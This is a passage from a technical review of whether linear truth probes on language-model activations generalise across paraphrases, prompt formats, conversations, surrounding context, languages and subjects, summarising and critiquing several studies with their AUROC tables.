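In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) tested rewordings with a frozen probe. Unusually, the linear probe's task was to tell apart two variants of the same model from their activations. Zolfaghari made these variants for each of five models with 1.4 billion to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning the "honest" variant on correct answers to questions and the "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

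Zolfaghari trained the probe on TruthfulQA questions and applied it unchanged to MMLU. She also applied it to 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions after replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure, or translating the questions into another language and back. The table gives the AUROC for each test. The ranges for Gemma-2-2B come from three training runs.

| Model | Original questions | MMLU | Synonyms | New structure | Back-translation |
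|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions were worded. The MMLU results make this doubtful, because MMLU questions share almost none of their wording with TruthfulQA, and a direction that depended on TruthfulQA's wording should have failed on MMLU too. If wording were the cause, larger changes should also have caused larger drops, but swapping in synonyms caused as large a drop as restructuring the whole sentence.

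A difference between the models could explain both patterns. Zolfaghari reports that the original computing environment was lost, and that the added weights in the paraphrase test may have been configured differently from those in the main experiment. If so, the test changed the models as well as the wording. Scoring the same 106 questions in their original wording, with the paraphrase test's added weights, would separate the two effects.

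Even if the drop came entirely from the wording, it would be weak evidence about ordinary truth probes. An ordinary probe compares true and false statements inside one model, whereas this one compared two models with different weights. A probe can tell two models apart even when the difference between them has nothing to do with honesty. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more variants on random subsets of unrelated data, and a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated these control variants was almost perpendicular to the "honesty" direction, so the two probes were not simply detecting the same difference. But removing the control direction still made the honesty probe less confident, so the two directions were not fully separate.

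The study's baseline, which probed unmodified models, is the part closest to an ordinary truth probe. Its probes reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. These models had no honest and dishonest variants, so the probes must have relied on differences between the correct and incorrect answers in the text. Testing the baseline probes on reworded questions would have been more informative about truth directions, but the paraphrase test covered only the fine-tuned variants. Zolfaghari states that the study does not test whether models track truth internally.

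### Asking whether the statement is correct

A prompt can also change while the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared activations for a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with activations for the same statement placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". They trained probes on the final-token activations from each version.

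For simple facts, the two truth directions were nearly perpendicular in most layers. By contrast, probes trained with differently worded questions, such as "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?", had closely aligned directions. The wording of the question therefore mattered much less than whether the prompt asked for a judgement. The alignment also shows that the two directions did not differ only because each probe fitted noise in its own training data.

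Probes trained on bare statements were frozen and then tested with the question added. Those for single facts and negated facts did badly at only a few layers and then recovered, even though the directions were perpendicular. The performance of arithmetic probes dropped sharply at the layers where the truth of bare equations first becomes readable, and the gap narrowed in later layers. Testing only one layer could therefore have shown either a robust probe or a collapse, depending on the layer.

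Two probes can be perpendicular and both work, because true and false statements can differ along several directions. Let d be the average activation of true statements minus the average activation of false ones. A probe w ranks the two averages correctly if w·d is positive. If d = (1, 3), then w·d is 1 for the probe (1, 0) and 3 for the probe (0, 1), so both rank the averages correctly. The angle between two truth directions is therefore weaker evidence than testing one probe on the other's data.

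Poulis and colleagues also checked which part of the prompt caused the change. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", so that the text ended with the statement, the truth direction stayed close to that of the bare statement. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference. So asking about a statement beforehand hardly alters its truth direction at the end of the statement. The large change appears after "Answer", where the model is about to produce its own verdict.

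The "Answer:" cue explains only part of the change. Prompts that ended with this cue but began with "Read the following sentence." or the nonsense "Green table running bright." also changed the direction, though less than requests for a judgement did. It is likely that the final token after "Answer:" encodes the model's upcoming reply as well as the truth of the statement, and that the question determines how closely the two are connected. If so, the prompt changes what else the activation contains where the probe reads it, but not the model's belief.

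Other evidence suggests that probes often still work when the prompt changes. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain statements can also work on question-answering prompts and on prompts that begin with worked examples.

### Conversations that continue after a false statement

The position of the probe matters even more in conversations. Bürger and colleagues found that probes trained on statements could detect falsehoods in short conversations, but in all their examples the true or false claim came at the end. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested conversations that continue after the claim.

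The researchers used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into conversations in which an assistant makes the claim. Three short formats ended with the claim, and a longer version of each added small talk after it. They used all six formats with and without a fixed closing phrase, which gave 12 datasets. To keep the probe from relying on familiar facts, they always tested it on a topic left out of its training data.

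Probes trained on plain statements worked well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones, where a few harmless lines followed the claim. Training on one of the short formats did not help.

This failure does not show that the model's assessment of the claim changed, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens took the activation at the end of the whole conversation, where information about whether an earlier sentence was true may be of little use to the model. Information flows only forwards through the text, so small talk after a sentence cannot affect the activation at the end of that sentence. A probe applied there would give the same reading in the short and the long conversation. Someone monitoring a long conversation could avoid the problem by applying the probe at the end of every sentence, but this would work only if the model recognised each falsehood as it processed the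 sentence.

As a remedy, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens propose bringing the claim back to the model's attention. They ended every conversation, in training and testing, with a key phrase, a question about whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations for all three formats and both models, but accuracy fell slightly on some of the short conversations.

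They then replaced the key phrase with a request to count the letters in the conversation. This helped less than the key phrase but more than adding nothing. Part of the benefit therefore comes from ending every text with the same words, which makes the final activations more alike. The rest presumably comes from asking about truth, which makes the model more likely to carry information about truth forward.

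Their accuracy figures concern the truth direction rather than the readings. Before applying the probe, they subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which would hide any shift that small talk caused equally in all the readings. The subtraction also means the probe can't classify a single new conversation, because the average for its format can't be calculated from one conversation. The good transfer to short conversations is therefore evidence that the direction stays useful, but not that a statement gets the same reading inside a conversation as on its own.

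### When the surrounding text is evidence

A question, a closing phrase or small talk gives no information about where Lima is, so adding it shouldn't change a belief about Lima. But some added text is evidence, and a probe fails if its reading doesn't change in response. For example, a person who hears that a photograph shows four children playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet.

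Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured both kinds of response. They used two datasets of claims with related premises. In SNLI, the premise and the claim both describe a picture that the model cannot see. In EntailmentBank, the claim is an answer to a school science question, such as whether New York's shortest days come in December or June, and the premises are facts that settle it. The prompt labelled each premise and each claim as "correct" or "incorrect". To get one reading for a claim, they combined the probe's outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the versions that called it correct and incorrect:

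reading = ½(1 + p⁺ − p⁻)

The table shows the average readings in Llama-2-7B from logistic regression probes trained on prompts with premises. For each dataset, the figures come from the layer with the highest accuracy.

| Text before the claim | Science, claim supported | Science, claim contradicted | Picture, claim supported | Picture, claim contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises labelled "correct" | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
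| Premises labelled "incorrect" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Without premises, the average reading over all claims was about 0.5 in both datasets, so relevant evidence moved the readings a long way in the right direction. Training on prompts with premises does not fully explain this shift, because a probe trained only on science claims without premises still averaged 0.78 on supported claims and 0.24 on contradicted ones.

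The model also seems to use the truth direction when it draws these inferences. Without changing the words of the prompt, Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama-2-13B's activations for the premises towards "false" along the direction that a probe had found. Readings on claims that the premises supported fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and readings on claims that they contradicted rose.

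Irrelevant text moved the readings too. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or with unrelated statements, and divided the resulting change by the change that the real premises caused:

error = |reading after irrelevant text − reading with no premise| / |reading after real premise − reading with no premise|

If the real premise raises a reading from 0.50 to 0.80 and random characters lower it to 0.35, the error is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. The probe trained on science claims without premises had an average error of 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated statements, so random characters moved a typical reading about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises lowered these errors to 0.52 and 0.58.

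An error this high doesn't necessarily mean that a probe is inaccurate, because the error doesn't account for the direction of the change. Real premises push readings towards the right answer, while irrelevant text may push some up and others down. The probe with an error of 1.04 classified 93% of the science claims correctly when they followed real premises. But irrelevant context clearly changed the readings on individual claims.

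When Schouten and colleagues used the model's probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a probe, the errors were 0.96 and 0.90. Irrelevant text therefore affected the model's own outputs too, so the probe is probably not the only source of the problem. Comparing against a prompt with no premise may also inflate the errors, since removing the premise changes the prompt's layout as well as its content.

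How models learn to represent truth may offer a further explanation. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a small artificial model that learned to separate true from false statements because true statements in its training text tended to occur together, as did false ones. In such text, whether one statement is true helps to predict what follows. A direction learned in this way could partly represent how reliable the surrounding text is, so an unrelated falsehood might lower the reading on the next sentence. Measuring whether unrelated true statements raise readings and unrelated false ones lower them would test this, but the errors Schouten and colleagues report do not separate rises from falls.

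Contradictory context is harder to judge than irrelevant context because the right response isn't always clear. Suppose a prompt labels "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" as incorrect. A model that relied on its own knowledge would disregard the label and still conclude that New York's shortest days come in December, while a model that accepted the label would not. Schouten and colleagues scored both policies and found that, in later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B followed the prompt's labels more closely than the original version did. Instruction tuning may teach a model to treat statements in a prompt as true, even when they contradict its own knowledge. A probe could then correctly measure what the model accepts in one conversation but poorly predict what it would say about New York in another.

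This defence doesn't work for the picture descriptions, because the model has never seen the picture and has no knowledge of its own to use instead of the prompt. If a prompt labels "Four children are playing in some water" as incorrect, the claim that the children are wet loses its support, and its reading should fall to about where it was without the premise. Supported claims still averaged 0.81 when the premise was labelled incorrect. Some of that may come from the claims themselves, since SNLI is known for claims whose wording gives away the label. Probes trained on claims without premises even gave supported claims a slightly higher average when the premise was labelled incorrect (0.71) than when it was labelled correct (0.67). For these claims, the readings depended far more on what the premise was about than on whether the prompt affirmed or denied it.

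## Do readings survive translation?

Translation replaces nearly all the wording of a sentence, while typos, synonyms and small talk leave much of it in place. "The city of Lima is in Peru" and its Russian translation have the same meaning but use different words and a different alphabet. A probe that learned to associate a certain English word with true statements could not rely on that word in Russian. If a probe trained on English examples still separates true statements from false ones in Russian, it has probably learned something about what the statements mean.

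A translation test is easier to pass when the two languages share an alphabet, because names often keep their spelling. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, tested models on claims such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming". The Portuguese version, "Colorado compartilha fronteira com Wyoming", keeps both names. Cues based on meaning remain even when the alphabet changes. Lima and Peru, for example, are closely associated in Russian too, so the test can't show whether a probe is tracking truth, association or common opinion.

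### Why a failure is hard to interpret

A model may answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on professional translations of TruthfulQA. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, the language with the fewest resources, though the gaps were smaller than expected. Across languages, they also did better on questions about universal knowledge than on questions that depend on place or time.

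If a model can recall where Lima is only from English text, a probe that tracks its beliefs should give the English statement a high reading and the Basque one a reading near 0.5. Such a probe can fail a translation test because the model lacks the fact in Basque, so a pass is more informative than a failure. Suppose a truth-tracking probe passes a test in Basque 60% of the time and a probe that tracks surface cues passes 5% of the time. If the probability that a probe tracks truth is 20% before the test, a pass multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the probability to 75%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, and lowers the probability to about 10%.

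A failure can come from faulty tokenization rather than from the model's knowledge or the probe. Ahmad and colleagues at first found that DeepSeek-67B judged Chinese claims no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.501. The tokenizer they had loaded was silently deleting all non-Latin script, so every Chinese prompt reached the model empty. With a working tokenizer, the AUROC was 0.855.

Only a frozen probe makes full use of a translation test, because a probe retrained on Russian statements can pick up Russian surface cues.

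### Statements about cities in 16 languages

Bürger and colleagues used the more demanding frozen-probe test. They fitted their general truth direction to simple English statements and applied it unchanged to German ones, most of which it classified correctly. They did not test whether the direction tracks the correctness of a model's answers in this experiment.

A direction fitted to one language could combine general truth with a feature that tracks truth only in that language, just as a direction fitted to affirmative statements combines t_G with t_P. The German result shows that an English-only feature did not dominate, but German is an easy test because it is closely related to English and common in training data.

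In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also measured the truth of statements, but in many more languages. They translated the 1,496 statements in `cities` into 15 other languages with Google Translate, and trained a separate linear probe for each language on five Qwen and Gemma models. The table gives the accuracy of some of these probes.

| Language | Gemma-7B | Qwen-7B |
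|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Indonesian | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Russian | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Chinese | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Burmese | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Tamil | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Oriya | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much text exists in each language. That explains most of the table but not the Chinese results. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, yet its 7B model did worse in Chinese than in Indonesian. Machine translation of hundreds of city names may have introduced errors, which would lower accuracy even if the model knew every city.

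Some of the low figures are also too far below chance to be explained by the probe finding nothing. The test sets held about 300 statements, so 0.39 is almost four standard errors below chance. A likely cause is that `cities` contains each city twice, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. If the true statement about Chennai is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a probe that has memorised Chennai statements as true will get the false one wrong. Probes probably memorise cities in this way when they find no clear signal of truth, so the Tamil result still suggests that Qwen-7B represented little about the truth of these sentences in a form that a linear probe could find.

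Li and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the probes' directions. Directions for languages with plenty of text were similar to one another, often most strongly in the middle layers. In a second dataset, of hotel opinions, the English direction in Qwen-1.8B had similarities above 0.6 with both the German and French directions. Directions for the other languages had low similarity to English and to one another. Li and colleagues report the same general pattern for `cities`.

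Low similarity is expected wherever the probes performed badly. If a probe's accuracy is 0.45, its direction is determined mostly by noise, so it won't resemble the English direction regardless of how the model represents truth. The high similarities are more informative, although applying a frozen English probe to the French statements would have been a more direct test.

### Comparing probes with the model's own verdicts

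Comparing a retrained probe with the model's own answers can still help to separate missing knowledge from other failures. Ahmad and colleagues made this comparison for eight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,500 true and false claims, each in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They asked the model in the claim's language whether the claim was true, and measured its verdict as the difference between its scores for "TRUE" and "FALSE". They trained a separate probe for each language on half of the claims and tested it on the rest. The probe and the verdict both concern the claim's truth, so they can be scored against the same labels.

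The table gives AUROCs. "Other" is the average over the seven languages apart from English.

| Model | Probe, English | Verdict, English | Probe, other | Verdict, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.923 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.740 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.857 | 0.704 |
| Llama-70B | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.935 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.942 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.861 |
| Average of all eight | 0.935 | 0.870 | 0.910 | 0.823 |

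Llama-3B's verdicts in Arabic were close to guessing, at 0.523, while a probe on the same model reached 0.871. Much of the information was in the model's activations, though someone who judged it by its Arabic answers would conclude that it didn't know the facts.

Ahmad and colleagues use these figures to divide the gap between English and the other languages into two parts:

verdict gap = (English probe − other probe) + (other probe's lead over the verdict − English probe's lead over the verdict)

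The first part, which averages 0.026, measures how much less information about truth the activations contain outside English. The second part, which averages 0.021, measures how much more of the available information the model's verdict leaves unused outside English. Together they make up the average gap of about 0.046.

Most of the models do not individually show the near-even split. The second part is 0.087 for Llama-3B and 0.060 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.001 for Llama-70B. It is −0.037 for DeepSeek-67B, because the probe's lead over the verdict was smaller outside English. In the larger models, weaker answers in other languages therefore mostly reflect weaker representations, at least as measured by a linear probe.

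Two features of the design may exaggerate how much knowledge the models encode but don't express in their answers. The probes were trained on 750 labelled claims, 73% of which follow three sentence templates, on twin cities, shared borders and official languages. A probe could learn which names tend to appear in true claims, and relearn this in each language. Ahmad and colleagues don't report a wording floor, which would show how well such cues alone predict the labels. The models also had to answer with the English words "TRUE" and "FALSE" in every language, so an Arabic prompt required switching languages as well as judging the claim.

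### A rotation between languages

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the unused information to the same facts appearing in a different orientation in each language. They give a small example that applies equally well to a frozen probe. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and a probe trained on English reads the first.

| | English activations | Arabic activations |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (4, 7), (6, 7) |
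| False claims | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | (4, 3), (6, 3) |

In English, the probe scores true claims 2 and false claims −2. In Arabic, one true and one false claim score 4, and another true and false claim score 6. The probe's AUROC is therefore 0.5, although the second number in each activation separates true from false claims perfectly. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), from the four Arabic activations and rotating the results 90 degrees clockwise gives the English activations, so the English probe can again separate true claims from false ones.

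Ahmad and colleagues' method, RoSh, applies this correction inside a running model. From 750 claims in both languages, it finds the rotation R that brings the activations of the translated claims as close as possible to those of their English counterparts. It then replaces an activation h with

(h − μ_other)R + μ_English

where the two μ's are the average activations for each language. The correction acts at up to three layers, and the model then finishes its computation as usual. Llama-3B's verdicts on Arabic claims rose from 0.523 to 0.841, and the average over all models and languages apart from English rose from 0.823 to 0.859. A rotation can't add information about which claims are true, so the information must already have been present. When Ahmad and colleagues paired the claims at random before fitting the rotation, the average fell to 0.621, well below its starting point. Matching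 each claim with its own translation was therefore essential.

These results suggest that a frozen English probe could fail in Arabic even though the model represents the relevant facts, because the Arabic activations are rotated and shifted. Ahmad and colleagues corrected the models' verdicts but did not test this on probes. A direct test would apply an English probe to Arabic activations before and after rotating them.

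### Which correct judgements survive translation

An AUROC for each language doesn't reveal whether a model or probe gets the same claims right in both. To measure this for the models' verdicts, Ahmad and colleagues use directional consistency. It is the share of claims judged correctly in English that the model also judges correctly in the other language:

directional consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

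An alternative measure is symmetric agreement, the share of claims that get the same verdict in both languages, but it gives a model credit for making the same mistake in both. The table shows two invented models, each tested on 100 claims.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 76 | 32 |
| Right only in English | 14 | 18 |
| Right only in the other language | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong in both languages | 4 | 48 |
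| Symmetric agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Directional consistency | 76/90 = 84% | 32/50 = 64% |

Each model's judgements are the same in English and in translation for 80 claims, but 48 of model B's 80 are wrong in both languages. Directional consistency excludes those 48 claims and measures only how often a correct English judgement stays correct after translation.

Directional consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy. A model that labelled every claim true would score 100%, because it would be right about the same true claims in both languages. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this by setting each language's cut-off at the median score, so that about half of the claims count as true. If errors in the two languages were independent, directional consistency would equal the accuracy in the other language. It averaged 0.843, compared with an accuracy of 0.727, so the models tended to be right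 about the same claims in both.

The same formula could be applied to a probe's readings on statements, to measure how often the probe classifies a fact correctly in both languages. This would be a closer measure of invariance than a separate AUROC for each language. But it would need to use the same cut-off for both languages, because separate cut-offs would hide any shift common to all the readings in one language.

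### Probes for the correctness of answers

In the broadest tests of frozen probes across languages, the probes predict whether a model's answer is correct rather than whether a statement is true. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, asked two 8-billion-parameter models factual questions and trained linear probes to predict whether the answers were right. They trained their main probe on French only and applied it unchanged to five other languages. The table shows AUROCs for probes applied at the end of Qwen3-8B's answers to MKQA, a set of translated questions.

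| Language | French-trained probe | Probe trained on that language | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 18% |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 18% |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 13% |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 16% |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 26% |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 12% |

Gaps in the model's knowledge are less of a confound in this experiment, because the labels depend on what the model answered in each language. If it answers a question correctly in French and wrongly in Japanese, the probe should read high in French and low in Japanese. The Japanese result is therefore a failure of the French probe. A probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87, so the Japanese activations contained information that the French probe missed.

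The results also depended on how the probe was fitted. A mass-mean probe scored 0.83 on the same Japanese answers but only 0.65 on Spanish. Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that transfer broadly weakens as languages become less similar, which holds for their main probe but not for the mass-mean probe.

The readings could shift even where the ranking survived. Kyriakou and colleagues measured how far the readings were, on average, from the actual share of correct answers. This error was 0.12 in French and 0.20 in Spanish, although the AUROC and the share of correct answers were the same in both languages. A cut-off chosen in French may therefore not suit Spanish.

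It is also unclear how much these probes detect truth rather than the difficulty of the question. A question about an obscure film is hard in any language, so a probe that detects difficulty would transfer well. In English, the French-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.70 when applied to the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and did no better when applied to the finished answer. For Spanish, using the finished answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.82, so difficulty visible in the question can't explain the whole result there.

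Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested frozen probes trained on Hindi or English on Hinglish, which mixes the two languages within a sentence. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage in the prompt, and the probes predicted whether each answer was faithful to the passage. The probes scored between 0.876 and 0.991 on Hinglish, and the Hindi probe did better than the English one in all six comparisons.

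These scores probably overstate how well the probes work on mixed language. Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some content words in the Hindi ones with English, so the Hindi probes were trained on Hindi versions of the same questions. The top score, 0.991, comes from Mistral-7B, which gave only 17 faithful answers to 2,242 Hindi questions and fewer than 23 to the Hinglish ones. A few answers could therefore change that score noticeably.

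The English probes are a cleaner test, but their results are odd. On Llama-3.1-8B, the English probe scored 0.924 on Hinglish, while probes trained and tested on English scored only 0.811. The labels may explain this gap. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer, so a correct reply in the wrong language would count as unfaithful. A probe might then score well partly by detecting which language the model was about to use.

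*MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports that its detector of wrong answers also works in French, Bangla and Amharic. But the detector combines several nonlinear classifiers and uses summary statistics from many layers, so its success is only weak evidence that languages share one truth direction.

### A shared space or an English one?

Researchers have two main explanations for why a probe can work in a language it wasn't trained on. One is that the middle layers represent meaning in a language-independent form, and the outer layers convert words into this form and back. The other is that the model converts the input into a representation shaped mainly by English, or whichever language dominated its training, and processes it in that form. Kyriakou and colleagues review both lines of research and find no consensus. Some studies have found that the middle layers favour English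 words even when the input and output are in other languages, while others have found no consistently dominant language.

Kyriakou and colleagues found that their French probe's performance fell most when they removed or scrambled the middle layers' contribution, and that removing some later layers could improve transfer. Both explanations predict this because they place the shared representation in the middle layers.

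If French and Japanese both pass through an English-like representation, a French probe should work well on English. Yet on MKQA the French probe did worse on English than on Spanish, Russian or Polish. A representation shared by all languages, with no special role for English, would not predict that order either, but similarity between languages could explain the good result for Spanish. On Kyriakou and colleagues' second dataset, the scores for the five languages were much closer, between 0.72 and 0.75, which fits a shared representation better.

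RoSh's results seem to support a special role for English, since rotating other languages' activations towards those for English improved the verdicts. But the models had to reply with English words, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't try rotating activations towards German or Spanish. If that worked equally well, English would be only one convenient reference point. The need for a rotation also counts against the simplest version of either account, in which all languages already line up in the middle layers.

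Both explanations predict that probes will often fail in languages with little training text, because a model that can't understand a sentence can't convert it into any common form. The low accuracies that Li and colleagues found in Tamil and Oriya therefore don't favour either explanation. The two make different predictions about sentences that the model does understand. If the model uses a language-neutral space, a truth direction learned from Hindi should work on Marathi about as well as one learned from English, and probes should read facts that the model learned only from Marathi text as well as any others. If the space is centred on English, the English direction should work better on Marathi than the Hindi one, and local facts that rarely appear in English should be harder for probes to read, even when the model answers questions about them correctly in Marathi.

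## Does a probe trained on one subject work on another?

Probe readings for statements on different subjects don't have to match, so researchers test whether a probe fitted to one kind of statement still separates true from false statements of another kind. If a model represented truth the same way for every subject, a probe fitted to statements about cities would also work on statements about medicines, novels and arithmetic.

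Researchers disagree about how well a probe trained on one subject works on another. Some have found probes that transfer between subjects with almost nothing in common, while others conclude that each task has its own truth direction.

### Transfer between simple facts

The most striking success came from probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on number comparisons. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations. The two kinds of statement share almost no words, so a cue specific to either dataset can't explain the result.

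A probe trained on one subject might work on another because both share a cue other than truth, such as how probable the text is. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on passages that were neither true nor false. Each passage ended in either LLaMA-13B's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. These probes did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some sets where probable sentences are usually false. The best truth probes also worked on negated sets, so they detected more than how probable the text was.

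The study in which city conjunctions transferred unusually well compared about 1,500 probes on more varied material, including news topics and multiple-choice questions. It scored them by recovered accuracy, which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 of 40 onwards, 36% of the probes had an average recovered accuracy above 80%. The best, a mass-mean probe trained to recognise the topics of encyclopedia entries, reached about 92%.

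A probe can recover 80% of the best direct probe's accuracy without being very accurate itself. If the best direct probe is 90% accurate on a two-way choice, another probe needs only 72% accuracy to reach that mark, and guessing recovers 56%. If the best direct probe is 62% accurate, guessing recovers 81%. The datasets also clustered by the study they came from, which suggests that prompt format, as well as subject, affected transfer.

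### Training on many datasets

A probe fitted to one dataset may pick up that dataset's peculiarities. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to average these out in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* by collecting 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, covering 17 kinds of task. They worked mainly with LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on both. A probe trained on many tasks was about 70% accurate on three tasks left out of its training: sentence completion, short factual questions and summarization. This was 14 percentage points better than a probe trained on one dataset. The number of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, and an average of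 ten examples per dataset was enough for good results.

A simple formula shows why variety could matter more than volume. In dataset i, let d_i be the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Split it into a part g that all the datasets share and a part s_i specific to that dataset:

d_i = g + s_i

A mass-mean probe trained on n datasets of equal size then points along

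w = g + (s_1 + … + s_n)/n

Suppose the specific parts are perpendicular to g and to one another, and each is three times as long as g. On a new dataset, only g helps the probe, while the specific parts in w add noise. If activations vary equally in every direction, the gap between true and false scores, relative to the spread of the scores, is

1/√(1 + 9/n)

times what a probe pointing exactly along g would achieve. This fraction is 0.32 for one dataset, 0.73 for ten and 0.90 for forty. More examples from the first dataset would give a better estimate of g + s_1 but would not remove s_1.

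Liu and colleagues' probe was 70% accurate on the tasks left out of training. It would have performed at chance if there were no shared part, so this is evidence that something is shared, though what is shared might not be truth. GPT models wrote the incorrect answers for some of the datasets, so the probe could partly detect who wrote an answer. A wording floor would help to check this. The probe also combined the outputs of attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) from several layers, so its success doesn't show that a single direction at one layer would work as well.

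### Why other researchers found separate directions

Azizian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Probes trained on one dataset usually did much worse on the others, although they transferred among the three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA). The study used three models with up to 8 billion parameters, and its other four datasets were one of questions about a passage, one of biology questions and two of mathematical problems.

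Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues describe this as near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. The activations in their main experiment have 3,584 dimensions, and two random vectors of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the numbers in an activation. For most pairs of datasets, the two probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. This is weak evidence of separate representations, because a sparse probe may keep any one of several numbers that carry the same information.

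Their strongest evidence comes from leaving a task out. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh. Even when they used labels from the seventh to find the best combination of the six other directions, the combination still did worse than the probe trained on the seventh. Each task's direction therefore includes something that the other six lack, like s_i in the formula, but the directions could still share a part.

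A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as the seven probes trained on one dataset each. Adding up the weights of those seven probes worked about equally well. This result is consistent with the seven directions being orthogonal or with their pointing the same way. Azizian and colleagues infer that they are orthogonal, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But directions that point the same way reinforce one another when added, and the sum of two identical probes ranks statements exactly as each one does.

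Azizian and colleagues wanted probes to accept no more than 30% of the wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Choosing the cut-off more cautiously lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers, down from 52%.

#### How much does the difference in labels explain?

Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers as right or wrong, whereas Marks and Tegmark labelled given statements as true or false. A model has probably learned enough to recognise that a researcher's statement that Baghdad is in China is false, but when it writes a wrong answer itself, its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A probe may then have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could look different for a poorly learned date and an arithmetic error. Probes for the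 correctness of a model's answers could therefore transfer poorly between subjects even if probes for the truth of statements transfer well.

However, this can't explain the whole conflict. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe also failed on other data, although its answers came from the dataset. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, also used supplied answers and found that the directions for different question sets were nearly perpendicular. To find a direction, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one for each of 50 questions, then averaged the differences. They compared the directions for science questions from ARC-Challenge, biology questions from MMLU and questions from TruthfulQA in five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. No cosine between directions exceeded 0.31, and most were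 below 0.17.

The paper concludes that models represent these kinds of correctness separately, but its own transfer results are partly evidence against this. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the ARC direction improved on choosing the answer the model found most probable.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
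| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
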